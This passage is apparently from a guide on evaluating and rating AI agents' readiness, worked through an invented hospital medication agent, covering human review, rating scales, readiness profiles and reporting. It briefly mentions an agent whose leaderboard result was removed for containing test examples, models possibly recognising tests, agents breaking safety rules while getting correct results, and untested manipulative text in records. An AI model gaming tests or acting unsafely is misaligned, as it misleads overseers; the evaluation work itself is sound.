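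Reviewed cases are also likely to be harder than average, because the policy picks out the ones the agent is unsure about. READY reports a break-even figure for each system, the lowest h at which its policy would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If people got only 75% of reviewed cases right, as the clinicians did on cases where the models disagreed, five of the 16 policies would still qualify. The clinicians' sample was small, and they worked from the models' reports rather than the patient records. The 75% figure is therefore a rough guide at best, but it suggests that 90% is optimistic.

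The 76% target is also low. It allows nearly a quarter of audits to be wrong, which is tolerable in a demonstration but not for work that could injure someone. Under a stricter definition of success, which required both a correct verdict and an investigation free of serious faults, the average share of cases sent to people rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the procedure then sent every case from two Gemini Flash systems to a person.

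The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. The main text describes a bound that allows for chance variation in how many cases go to review, but the calculation in the appendix treats the observed review rate as fixed. On a rough recalculation, correcting this lowers the narrowest pass, GPT-5.6 Luna's 76.4%, by only about 0.1 points. The bound also leaves out uncertainty about the assumed 90%, which matters more. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption, and recommend using a lower confidence bound for h when it comes from separate measurements.

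The paper also describes the mix of cases as natural, but the benchmark deliberately balanced the likely answers and took 30 cases for each of 25 questions. The results are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting reliability in a real audit department. Scale AI, whose business includes evaluating AI, stands to gain if companies adopt such demanding tests. The formula is simple arithmetic that anyone can check, and the paper reports results contrary to what was expected, but its review rates are not a reliable guide for another task.

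### Setting a limit for unreviewed work

A single figure for R can hide poor results on the lists nobody checks. If half the lists went out unreviewed and only 92% of those were correct, the hospital could still reach 95% overall if 98% of the reviewed lists were correct. Patients whose lists weren't reviewed would be four times as likely to get a wrong one.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) instead limits the error rate among released answers. In its system, one AI program writes an answer and another scores it, and the first may try again if the score is too low. Experts mark a sample of the answers that pass. Cho and Sun then test whether each combination of score threshold and number of attempts keeps the error rate within the limit. Of the combinations that pass this test, they choose the one that releases the most work. Testing many combinations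 makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so they require stronger evidence for each. They also prove that raising the threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, which is a reason to check the released work directly.

On questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts marked more examples. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either broke the limit or released at most 1.30% of the work. The method gives strong protection, but experts still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions, and the method does not measure how well they did so.

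The hospital can calculate both figures from the same test. Nine of its 420 unreviewed lists (2.1%) were wrong, and the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.7%. The unreviewed lists therefore also meet the 95% requirement.

### Whether people and AI do better together

An agent and its overseers can together meet their target and still do worse than one of them would alone. Studies usually compare the human–AI pair with whichever does better alone. In the largest recent review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

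*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern with mostly older kinds of AI, with the pair falling short by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which side was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair gained 0.46 where people were better and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect either way among its studies from 2022–23.

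*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss can happen. In the study, 46 physicians first answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. They rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice. When they thought a source supported a wrong AI answer, they gave up a correct answer of their own in 15 of 23 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites three randomised trials in which access to AI also gave physicians no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

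These averages do not predict what will happen in a particular hospital. The experiments covered very different tasks, and relatively few tested the AI alone. Many also differed from the hospital's arrangement, in which the agent finishes some lists by itself and pharmacists check others. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

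The hospital can check whether review helps by comparing h with the share of the same lists that were correct before review. Review raised that share from 66.7% to 95%. If a later agent got 97% of the reviewed lists right by itself and only 95% were correct after the pharmacists reviewed them, review would be doing harm.

The joint test does not show whether pharmacists do better with the agent than without it. To find out, the hospital has to have pharmacists prepare some of the same cases from scratch. If pharmacists working alone got 99% right, the agent would pass the 95% test and still make care worse.

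### When people step in during the work

READY can try hundreds of thresholds on one set of saved runs only because the review comes after the agent has finished. Suppose the hospital let the agent pause halfway through a list to ask the pharmacist whether the ward meant to stop a tablet. The reply could change which records the agent opens next, what it writes and whether it asks again. A saved run without a reply can't show how the list would have turned out with one.

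Chatrath and colleagues therefore say that testers must run or simulate each such policy separately, but they leave large-scale trials to future work. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) used separate runs for each threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 reduced the share of decisions the agent made alone from 69.1% to 43.9%. At 0.5, one of the 251 decisions it made alone was invalid. The mistake was recoverable, and all 65 jobs the agent completed without help succeeded, so a tester who counted only finished jobs would have missed the invalid decision.

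A simulation also has to predict how people will respond, which is difficult even when their part seems simple. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Working without AI, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. This rose to 42% when the AI withheld a prediction and notified them it was deferring to them. The patients in this comparison had the same kinds of illness and the clinicians had the same training. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. A simulation that used the 31% figure would have overestimated how well the clinicians did when the AI deferred to them.

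The hospital needs a live trial to test a policy that involves questions or corrections during the work. It can use simulations to narrow the choice to two or three policies, then assign new discharges to them at random. The pharmacists who would normally answer the agent should do so in the trial, on their ordinary shifts. A second pharmacist, who does not know which policy produced each list, should check every list before it leaves the hospital. The hospital should score each list as it was before that check. It should also record how many minutes each policy takes, including the time pharmacists need to resume the work the agent interrupted.

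## Choosing between pass or fail, levels and profiles

The invented hospital's tests have shown that enough lists are correct when they reach the pharmacy, but have not shown that severe failures are rare enough. The hospital must now turn these results into a rating, which can be a single pass or fail, a level on a scale, or a profile that gives a separate result for each requirement.

### A decision or a description

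The main argument for pass or fail is that someone eventually has to authorise or refuse the agent. A level postpones that decision, because someone still has to decide whether level 3 out of 5 is good enough. Levels also encourage bargaining. A supplier whose agent fell just short can press for one more point, and a manager who has promised savings can describe level 2 as nearly level 3.

The US military has graded its units' readiness for decades under this kind of pressure. Herrera (2020), in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, explains that the forces assess themselves and that Congress often uses the reported levels to decide how much money they need. A low rating can therefore help a unit's case for funds, while a high one may reflect well on its commander. Richard Betts, who wrote an earlier book on the subject, complains of "gamesmanship" in his foreword to Benjamin Hull's *Ready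 or Not: The Military Readiness Paradox* (2026). He calls readiness a buzzword that people use to support whatever position they hold on defence programmes. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far these incentives distort the ratings, because the military classifies the data on individual units.

The argument for grades is that a bare "fail" leaves out most of what the tests found. An agent might fail because it made dozens of dangerous errors, or because it met all but one requirement and the test was too small to show whether it met the last. The hospital needs a better agent in the first case and more test cases in the second. With grades, the hospital can also approve limited use, since an agent that isn't ready to send lists by itself may be ready to draft them for a pharmacist.

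A pass-or-fail rating doesn't end the bargaining either, because people can argue over the pass mark. The hospital's arrangement passed by only a few lists, so anyone who could change the pass mark after testing could choose the outcome. The hospital has to set the requirements before testing, whatever kind of rating it uses.

The hospital can both give a yes or no for each proposed use, such as drafting lists or sending them, and attach a profile that explains the answer. A single level is harder to justify, as the existing scales show.

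### Levels for a technology's maturity

The best-known scale is NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked successfully in operation. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes how a European Commission project adapted them to AI. Levels 1 to 4 cover laboratory work, levels 5 and 6 cover realistic or simulated conditions, and levels 7 to 9 cover the setting where people will use the system.

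NASA designed the scale for conventional hardware and software. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7 with a prototype that works in the field, then fail on data unlike its training data. The levels also leave out the quality of the data and whether users understand the system. Browne and Bailey would add minimum standards for five things: whether the system pursues its commanders' aims within their rules, whether testing justifies confidence in it, how the organisation governs it, its data, and its users. Vasquez and colleagues report that, in case studies, some commercially mature systems at technology level 9 scored only 1 on a scale built on these five things.

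A technology level also means little without a stated scope. The European project found that only narrow AI applications reached high levels, while more general versions of the same technology were still at the research stage. Vasquez and colleagues therefore rate a system for the full scope its description claims. A medication agent proven for years on surgical wards but advertised for all adult patients would get the lower level that its evidence supports for all adults. Their top level also requires monitoring for declining performance, so a system launched without monitoring cannot reach it.

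These levels could help a hospital decide which products are worth testing. They can't replace the test, because a product's long record elsewhere doesn't show how well it will work with this hospital's pharmacists. Human readiness levels have a similar limitation, since they rate a design rather than the people on duty.

### Levels for a particular task

Military ratings come closer to what the hospital needs because they apply to a particular unit and a particular job. The unit's commander judges whether it can carry out each of its mission-essential tasks, the tasks its assigned missions require. The scale Herrera describes has three tiers: yes, qualified yes and no. Hull, who argues for changes to readiness reporting, sets out a four-level scale for missions and their essential tasks.

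The commander's judgement can account for things that a count of people and vehicles would miss, such as a crew that has never trained together. But the commander is assessing their own unit and has an interest in the result. A middle grade like "qualified yes" is especially easy to misuse, because it lets people avoid an argument without committing to anything. It helps the reader only if the commander has to name the shortfall and say what the unit can still do.

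Ratings of this kind are also hard to compare. Herrera suggests that Congress consider common measures across the Department of Defense, which would make it easier to compare units from different services. Ratings from two hospitals would also be hard to compare if each hospital used its own definition of a correct list.

The MLCommons ladder also rates one task at a time, but it rates the agent without its overseers. McGregor and colleagues give a reason for the position of each rung:

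| Rung | What the agent must show | Reason for its position |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task | These benchmarks already exist, so they cheaply rule out weak agents |
| R1 Capable | It does the task in usual circumstances | Buyers have little interest in the safety of an agent that can't do the job |
| R2 Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks | Later claims need a defined scope |
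| R3a Confidential, R3b Controlled, R3c Robust | It protects private information, follows the user's direction and copes with unusual circumstances | Testers can examine all three in parallel |
| R4 Secure | It resists attack and misuse | Agents that lack the earlier properties are rarely secure |
| R5 Reliable | It is predictable, explains its actions and has other remaining qualities | This rung collects whatever the others leave out |

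In December 2025, no agent had clearly done well enough on any task for MLCommons to start building an R1 test. McGregor and colleagues considered airline booking, retail orders, phone support and running a vending machine. On the first three, they judged that agents succeeded four times in a row too rarely. Agents "may have" reached the necessary standard only on the vending task.

The phone-support result is now out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If that is the average success rate for a single attempt, the average chance that four attempts all succeed is at least 0.993⁴, or about 97%. The ladder has changed less than the agents. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page lists a team working on agents, but version 0.1 appears to be the only ladder published, and a review from October 2026 still calls it a prototype.

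The bottom rung is also weaker than McGregor and colleagues suggest, because a low score on a research benchmark can result from faults in the benchmark. They accept that a high score is weak evidence of ability, but they treat a low score as good evidence that agents can't do the task. Their example is τ-Bench Airline, where faulty tasks had lowered scores. Scores can also be too high. In December 2025 Princeton University removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

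### Levels for freedom to act

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for companies that use agents, proposes levels based on what an agent may do:

- **Level 0:** The agent runs only in a sandbox, a closed test environment.
- **Level 1:** It finds and summarises approved information.
- **Level 2:** It prepares actions, and a person approves each one.
- **Level 3:** It carries out limited actions within set rules.
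- **Level 4:** It carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with regular reviews and records that let someone reconstruct each decision.

Managers can use this scale directly, since each level comes with a permission. But the hospital's agent works at level 2 for the 30% of lists that a pharmacist reviews and at level 3 for the rest. A report that gave only one level would leave out either the pharmacist's review or the lists that nobody checks.

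Sure also scores each agent from 0 to 4 on 12 dimensions, such as tool safety and human oversight. An agent should score at least 3 on the high-risk dimensions before a company deploys it. In an invented example, an agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, but the requester isn't authorized to approve payments above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the surrounding software must block it until someone with enough authority approves it, which a tester can check.

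The scoring is less suitable for the hospital. A behaviour that depends on human review scores only 1, while one that software enforces scores at least 3. The pharmacists' review raised the share of correct lists from 88.5% to 97.0%, but a low score for manual control would not reflect that improvement. Software that reliably enforced a bad rule could still score 3. Sure's cases are illustrations rather than trials, so the improvements they show are not evidence that companies using the framework have fewer failures.

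### Keeping the rating apart from the evidence

Two agents can have the same documented safeguard even though only one has used it in a test. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by recording both how good a safeguard is and how that was established. The idea comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its assurance levels describe how rigorously evaluators checked a product, regardless of which security functions its maker claims.

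AgentStripes gives each released version of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. The assessment works as follows:

1. Assessors rate up to 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). One example is that actions with real effects wait for a person's approval.
2. They record the evidence for each rating. Documentation earns a credit of 0.50, code usually 0.70, the developer's own test runs 0.85, a published test that anyone can repeat 0.95, and tests by the assessor or an independent party 1.00.
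3. They multiply each rating, divided by 3, by its evidence credit. They then take a weighted average, in which capabilities count one, two or three times according to how much harm a weakness could do. Every 12.5 points out of 100 earns one stripe.
4. They apply gates that can hold an agent below the level its score has earned. For example, an agent with a poor rating on any of the main safety capabilities can't get more than one stripe. No agent can get more than two until test runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.

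A level therefore depends on evidence as well as design. An agent with excellent but untested safeguards stays at two stripes, and reaching seven requires testing by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor.

Naik and colleagues say nobody should use the stripes to accept an agent for deployment. The stripes rate how well the developers built the agent, but they don't cover its success rate on a task or the people who oversee it. The hospital can still borrow the practice of recording evidence separately, so that readers can tell whether "95% correct" comes from a supplier's brochure or an independent test.

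### How averages hide a dangerous weakness

Suppose an agent has perfect ratings, all from independent tests, on 39 of the 40 capabilities, but nothing stops it from taking harmful actions without approval. Counting the remaining capability as zero removes 3 of the 78 units of weight, so the agent still scores 96 out of 100. That score is enough for seven stripes, but the safety gate reduces the agent to one.

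MLCommons publishes an illustrative profile that shows the same problem. BodegaBot, a fictional agent that orders stock for a small shop, scores 90% for capability, 95% for staying within bounds, 84% for user control and 23% for handling unusual circumstances. The average of 73% could pass for a decent result, but the profile shows the shopkeeper that the agent may fail when a delivery goes wrong.

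Some evidence supports combined scores. According to Naik and colleagues, a 2025 framework called CLEAR merges cost, speed, success, assurance and reliability into one number. That number correlated at 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments in companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The result suggests that experienced people consider more than accuracy. But the ratings are opinions, so the result doesn't show that agents with high scores cause less harm. The evidence for Bousetouane's combined index was no stronger.

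Separate gates also matter because an agent can produce the correct result while acting unsafely. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of leading agents on personal tasks involving email, calendars and bills. About 10% of the attempts that produced the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, and a tester who checked only the results would have passed them.

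A badly chosen gate can block a useful agent over a minor defect, so the hospital should reserve gates for requirements that nothing else can make up for. It has two such requirements, one on the share of correct lists and one on the rate of severe failures. It can report everything else as information.

### When ranks become quantities

Levels are ordered, but the steps between them vary in size. Moving from technology level 8 to 9 may take a year of routine operation, while moving from 3 to 4 may require a new invention. Averaging levels treats these steps as equal. If a hospital combined a proven record system at level 9 with an experimental agent at level 3, the average would be 6, even though the whole system would depend on the agent. Vasquez and colleagues give such a system the level of its weakest essential part, which here is 3.

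AgentStripes doesn't entirely avoid this error. Its ratings and evidence levels are both ranks, but the formula multiplies them as if they were measurements. A safeguard that the documentation describes as strong scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while one that assessors find in the code and judge adequate scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. A developer can therefore score slightly higher by describing a strong safeguard than by implementing an adequate one. Naik and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score.

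The hospital's 97.0% is different because it is based on a count of lists. An agent that gets 20 lists wrong makes twice as many errors as one that gets 10 wrong. Converting the result to "level 4" would discard that information without adding any.

### Thirty agents, twelve undetermined

Naik and colleagues tried AgentStripes on 30 public software projects that contained agents. Panels of three AI judges, all Claude models, read a selection of each project's code and documents. The researchers didn't run the agents, and without evidence from test runs, no agent could get more than two stripes.

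Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were undetermined, meaning that the judges lacked the evidence to decide a requirement that could change the level. Naik and colleagues reported these as ranges, nine from zero to one stripe and three from one to two. In every case, the relevant material was in the project but not in the selection the judges received, so an undetermined result did not mean they had found a safeguard missing. In three projects, the selection cut off the introductory document after 6,000 characters, before the instructions for starting the agent.

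A second panel that judged the same evidence reached the same level for 27 of the 30 agents. When both the panel and the selection of files changed, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The panels still agreed on most of the individual ratings that both gave. The levels differed because one panel could rate a gate that the other had to leave blank.

A score such as 51.25 out of 100 is therefore far more precise than the method behind it. The developers chose the evidence credits, and raising the credit for all code evidence to 0.90 would have increased the average score by almost ten points. The gates affected the levels far more than the other settings did. In 2,000 random variations of the credits, weights and similar settings, the level changed for at most one agent, while lowering the minimum safety rating from 2 to 1 changed it for 13.

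Naik and colleagues adopted their rule for missing evidence after seeing results under an earlier rule, which had put no agents at zero stripes, 26 at one and four at two. The new rules put nine at zero, 20 at one and one at two, counting the lower end of each range. They disclose this and call the 30 projects a development sample. They also ran the trial themselves, without human raters, so it shows how their procedure works but not whether agents with more stripes are safer.

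For a readiness report, the most useful part of the trial is how it handled missing evidence. Vasquez and colleagues take the opposite approach in their classifier, which estimates readiness from a written description. It lowers a level if the description reveals a problem, but not if the description omits a topic. That is reasonable for sorting research projects by their summaries, but in a hospital it would reward a supplier for leaving out bad news. An unanswered question about a gate should therefore prevent a full rating.

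An organisation could also use "undetermined" as an excuse for never running a test. Naik and colleagues plan to distinguish material that the judges didn't receive from material that doesn't exist. Similarly, the hospital should use "undetermined" only where it ran a suitable test that couldn't settle the question, and it should state what evidence would settle it. If a supplier refused to provide records, or the hospital never tested the agent's stop control, the report should count that requirement as not met.

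### Why properties don't mature in one order

A ladder suggests that an agent acquires its good qualities in sequence. McGregor and colleagues use one because building tests for thousands of tasks is expensive and they don't want to waste effort on agents that can't do the work. In their illustrative profile, BodegaBot isn't eligible for a security test until it does better on the lower rungs.

The sequence is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it isn't a good guide to how agents behave. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, note that an agent can expose sensitive data in routine use, without any attacker, because it misunderstands who should see what. So a hospital has to test confidentiality alongside basic competence. An agent can also be ahead on a harder property and behind on an easier one, as GPT-6 Astra was when researchers added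 hazards to ordinary tasks.

An agent's readiness can also fall. One AI version of the technology readiness levels includes "switchbacks", which return a project to an earlier level when its developers find they have to redo part of the work. An updated model might write better lists but hand over difficult cases less often, and a single level could not show both changes.

A profile avoids the problem because each property can rise or fall independently. But it is harder to read than a level, and a busy manager may want a single number, which a profile doesn't give. Naik and colleagues compromise by making only some requirements sequential. Every agent must pass the gates in order but can improve its other capabilities in any order, because agents differ too much in design for one sequence to suit them all.

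### Rating the hospital's agent

The invented hospital has two gates, and its tests gave a clear answer on only one:

| Requirement | Result | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of lists correct | 582 of 600 correct (97.0%); lower bound 95.6% | The hospital's own test of the agent and pharmacists on held-out cases | Met |
| Fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 lists | None in 600; up to five per 1,000 still plausible | The hospital's own test of the agent alone on the same cases | Undetermined |

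Even a rate of correct lists far above 95% can't make up for the uncertainty about severe failures. The hospital also can't say that the agent failed the second requirement, because the agent made no severe errors. To show that the agent meets the requirement, the hospital would need the 2,995 clean lists calculated earlier.

Having a pharmacist review every list would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't settle the question either. If the agent made five severe errors per 1,000 lists and pharmacists caught 85% of them, 0.75 per 1,000 would get through, which is within the limit. At the lower bound of the pharmacists' detection rate, 72.5%, about 1.4 would get through. The second figure is deliberately pessimistic because it combines two worst plausible values. But the pharmacists' rate comes from a mixture of seeded errors, and they may be better or worse at catching severe ones.

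The hospital therefore gives a conditional rating, which holds only while named restrictions and safeguards are in place. The configuration and the tested review threshold must not change. A pharmacist must review every list that includes a high-risk drug, such as insulin or a blood thinner, and the hospital must confirm that the pharmacists have time for these extra reviews. The hospital must also keep checking lists for severe failures, and the rating should end on a fixed date unless the new evidence justifies renewing it.

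A stricter hospital could reasonably refuse to start until it had tested all 2,995 lists. Its patients would avoid the agent's unknown risk but remain under the present arrangements, which may also produce severe errors. If the hospital has never measured those errors, it can't tell which choice is safer. A conditional rating doesn't remove this uncertainty, so the person who authorises the agent has to know that the limit on severe failures is still unproven and accept responsibility for going ahead.

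## Writing the report and having it checked

The hospital has its test results and a conditional rating, but most of the people who will rely on them had no part in the tests. A pharmacist who joins the team next spring, or a manager who wants to use the agent at a second site, will know about the tests only from the report.

### What the report has to contain

| Entry | Why the reader needs it |
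|---|---|
| Configuration | To check that the agent in use is the one the hospital tested |
| Task specification | The rating covers only these cases, permissions and definitions of success |
| Team tested | Other pharmacists, or the same ones on a busier rota, may catch fewer errors |
| Rating | Someone has to act on the results, including the result for each gate |
| Evidence strength | A supplier's brochure and an independent test can give the same figure |
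| Counts with bounds | To judge how much of a result could be luck |
| Severe failures | The share of correct lists does not show how bad the wrong ones were |
| Assumptions | If one proves false, the reader knows which results to stop trusting |
| Conditions of use | A conditional rating means nothing without them |
| Untested circumstances | Readers may assume that the testers ruled out any problem the report leaves out |
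| Expiry date | Without one, nobody has to look at the evidence again |
| Who may authorise use | A rating is advice, and a named person has to accept the remaining risk |

Small details of a test can change its results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the AI developer Anthropic found that even switching from multiple-choice to open questions can make a difference. Anthropic recommends documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test. For the hospital, the set-up includes the model version, the format of the patient records and the instructions to the markers. Knowing the exact version is also useful because, as the World Economic Forum points out, many agents in one organisation may run on the same model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them at once.

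Report writers will probably be most tempted to shorten the list of untested circumstances. Under Bousetouane's rule, an agent that lacks enough evidence in any of the four areas of his index counts as incomplete and can't be released until someone supplies that evidence. A hospital can't apply this rule to every untested circumstance, because no test covers everything, but it can separate the gaps that block use from those that the person who authorises the agent may accept.

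### Cards, safety cases and authorisation profiles

A supplier may already provide documents that cover part of what a readiness report needs. A model card describes a model's training data, test results and known limits. A system card describes an application that uses the model, including its risks and safeguards. An agent card lists an agent's components, tools and memory. The World Economic Forum notes that none of these cards covers how much authority an agent has in a particular use. They also can't show how well a customer's staff will oversee the agent. For example, OpenAI's system card for Operator reported how often the agent asked for confirmation, but OpenAI could not know how carefully each customer would read the requests.

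A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes much the same form. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

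Numbered claims let critics reject one and see which conclusions depend on it, which a one-page report can't do. But the misalignment part alone is more than 60 pages long, and it assesses the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models, which has little bearing on whether an agent can prepare medication lists. A safety case for the hospital could cover the right task and still omit the pharmacists' detection rate, because whoever writes it chooses the evidence. The hospital could write a safety case for the regulator and attach it to the shorter report.

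The closest existing document is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which the World Economic Forum published with the consultancy Capgemini in May 2026. An organisation writes one profile for each use of an agent and keeps it up to date. It has seven sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity, purpose and limits |
| B | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions |
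| C | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint for each action that has serious consequences |
| D | How software enforces those limits |
| E | The required evidence and the thresholds the agent must reach |
| F | Monitoring, incidents and a log of changes |
| G | Approvals, review dates and triggers for renewed approval |

Each section has a completion test. For example, section D is complete only when nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation and the organisation has tested ways to pause the agent. A "deployment owner", who answers for the agent's results, and a "risk owner", who accepts its risks, must both approve the design before the organisation builds the controls. The profile therefore covers permissions and responsibility well, and the hospital can use both roles.

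It is weaker on evidence. The agent must reach the thresholds in section E, but the completion tests for release don't require a minimum number of cases or a lower confidence bound. If the agent falls short, the team repeats the earlier steps until the agent passes. The tests also don't require new cases, so a team could keep adjusting its agent to the same 600 lists.

The Forum recommends that overseers regularly practise on cases with known answers, but the completion tests check only whether supervision is active and whether staff have practised passing problems on. A hospital could therefore complete all seven sections without finding out how many errors its pharmacists miss.

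### What developers disclose

Most suppliers publish much less than any of these documents would contain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents. For 25, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. The developers may have run tests that they did not publish, but a hospital would need to see the results to use them.

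Published benchmark results would fill few of these gaps. Naik and colleagues listed 103 benchmarks for agents and searched their titles and abstracts for keywords. Only 8 appeared to cover whether an agent has authority to act, 11 appeared to cover actions with serious consequences, and 3 appeared to cover the security of the agent's memory. Keyword searches miss things, so these counts are rough. Still, a hospital should make test records a condition of the contract, because it is unlikely to find them online later.

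### Wording that misleads

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person reviews or approves an agent's work. The phrase would accurately describe the hospital's arrangement even if pharmacists approved every list without reading it. The report should instead state that pharmacists reviewed 180 of 600 lists and corrected 51 of the 60 reviewed lists that were wrong.

Readers may miss a failed test if a report gives a percentage without its count. If the hospital had tested only 100 lists and 97 had been correct, the success rate would still have been 97%, but the lower confidence bound would have been about 92.4%, below the required 95%. "No severe failures" also needs a count, since the hospital could have written it after testing only 20 lists.

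The report also has to make clear whose result the percentage is. The hospital's 97.0% is the share of lists that the agent and pharmacists got right together, while the agent alone got 88.5% right. A manager who read that "the agent is 97% accurate" might move the pharmacists to other work. Without them, 69 of the 600 test lists would have been wrong instead of 18.

Calling an agent "safe" can hide a poor choice of measure. Ryan reports an example from Anthropic in which a model that refused every question about suicide could do well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail to direct someone in crisis to human help. An author who calls an agent "safer" should therefore name the failure that became less common and give the counts before and after.

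Conditions can also disappear when someone copies a rating into a slide or an email. Bousetouane calls one of his ratings "ready with caveats", which is easy to shorten to "ready". The hospital can make this less likely by putting its main condition in the rating itself.

### The hospital's report

The hospital's main condition is that a second pharmacist independently check every list that contains a high-risk drug. With one pharmacist and the most pessimistic plausible figures, about 1.4 severe errors per 1,000 lists would get through, which is over the limit. If a second pharmacist caught 72.5% of the errors the first one missed, about 0.4 per 1,000 lists would get through.

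That estimate assumes every severe error involves a high-risk drug and that the two pharmacists don't tend to miss the same errors. The second pharmacist should therefore work from the patient's records without seeing the first one's verdict. The software should hold the list until both have finished, so nobody can skip the check when they're busy.

The hospital also has to define "contains" carefully. If the agent left a patient's blood thinner off the list, the list would contain no high-risk drug, and a rule based only on that list would miss one of the most dangerous errors. The rule must therefore cover any patient whose records mention a high-risk drug.

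Everything in the following report is invented, including the dates. Figures after "at least" or "up to" are one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | Conditional: ready only if a second pharmacist independently checks every list containing a high-risk drug |
| Dates | Issued 7 December 2026. Expires 7 June 2027, or earlier if the configuration, task or oversight policy changes |
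| Configuration | Discharge medication agent, release 1.0. The attached record gives the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings |
| Task | Correct the medication lists of all adults going home and send them to the pharmacy, as defined in the attached specification |
| Requirements | As lists reach the pharmacy: at least 95% correct, and fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 |
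| Team tested | The discharge pharmacists on the attached rota. They caught 34 of 40 seeded errors (85%; at least 72.5%) |
| Oversight policy | A pharmacist reviews every list below the tested confidence threshold. In the test this was 180 of 600 lists (30%). Of the 420 that nobody reviewed, 9 were wrong |
| Correct lists | Requirement met: 582 of 600 (97.0%; at least 95.6%). Agent alone: 531 of 600 (88.5%; at least 86%) |
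| Severe failures | Undetermined: none in 600 lists by the agent alone, so the true rate could be up to five per 1,000 |
| Evidence strength | The hospital's own tests on held-out cases. No independent test |
| Assumptions | Future patients resemble those in the test. Pharmacists catch severe errors as often as they caught seeded ones. The markers' answers are right |
| Conditions of use | 1. One pharmacist reviews every list containing a high-risk drug, whatever the agent's confidence, and a second checks it independently before it goes out. A list counts if such a drug appears on it or in any of the patient's three records. 2. The second check continues until 2,995 lists have passed without a severe failure. 3. Every shift has enough pharmacists for these checks and a stop control that works |
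| Not tested | Live discharges; the extra workload of the second check; text in a record that tries to manipulate the agent; pharmacists not on the rota |
| Authorisation | The chief pharmacist (deployment owner) and the medical director (risk owner) must both sign. Any pharmacist on duty may stop the agent |
| For patients | A computer program prepares your medication list. A pharmacist checks at least 3 in 10 lists, and two pharmacists check yours if you take a high-risk drug such as insulin or a blood thinner. In tests, about 3 lists in 100 still contained a mistake. If anything looks wrong or is missing, ring the number on your list |

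The count of 2,995 lists needs its own rules, which the hospital can attach to the report. The hospital should draw the lists at random from all discharges, since a severe failure can also occur on a list without a high-risk drug. A pharmacist outside the team should mark each list as it stood before the second check. If the lists were marked as they stood after that check, a clean result would not show that the hospital could safely stop checking. Marking 2,995 lists at ten minutes each takes about 500 hours.

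A severe failure should end the count, and the second check should continue until a new report replaces this one. If the hospital restarted the count instead, an unsafe agent could eventually pass by luck. An agent that averaged one severe error per 1,000 lists would have a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Independence, access and the right to publish

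Everything in this report comes from the hospital, which may want the agent to pass. Other fields handle this in different ways. Naik and colleagues mention a badge for good practice in open-source software that developers award to themselves, whereas licensed laboratories carry out evaluations under the Common Criteria, the security standard described earlier.

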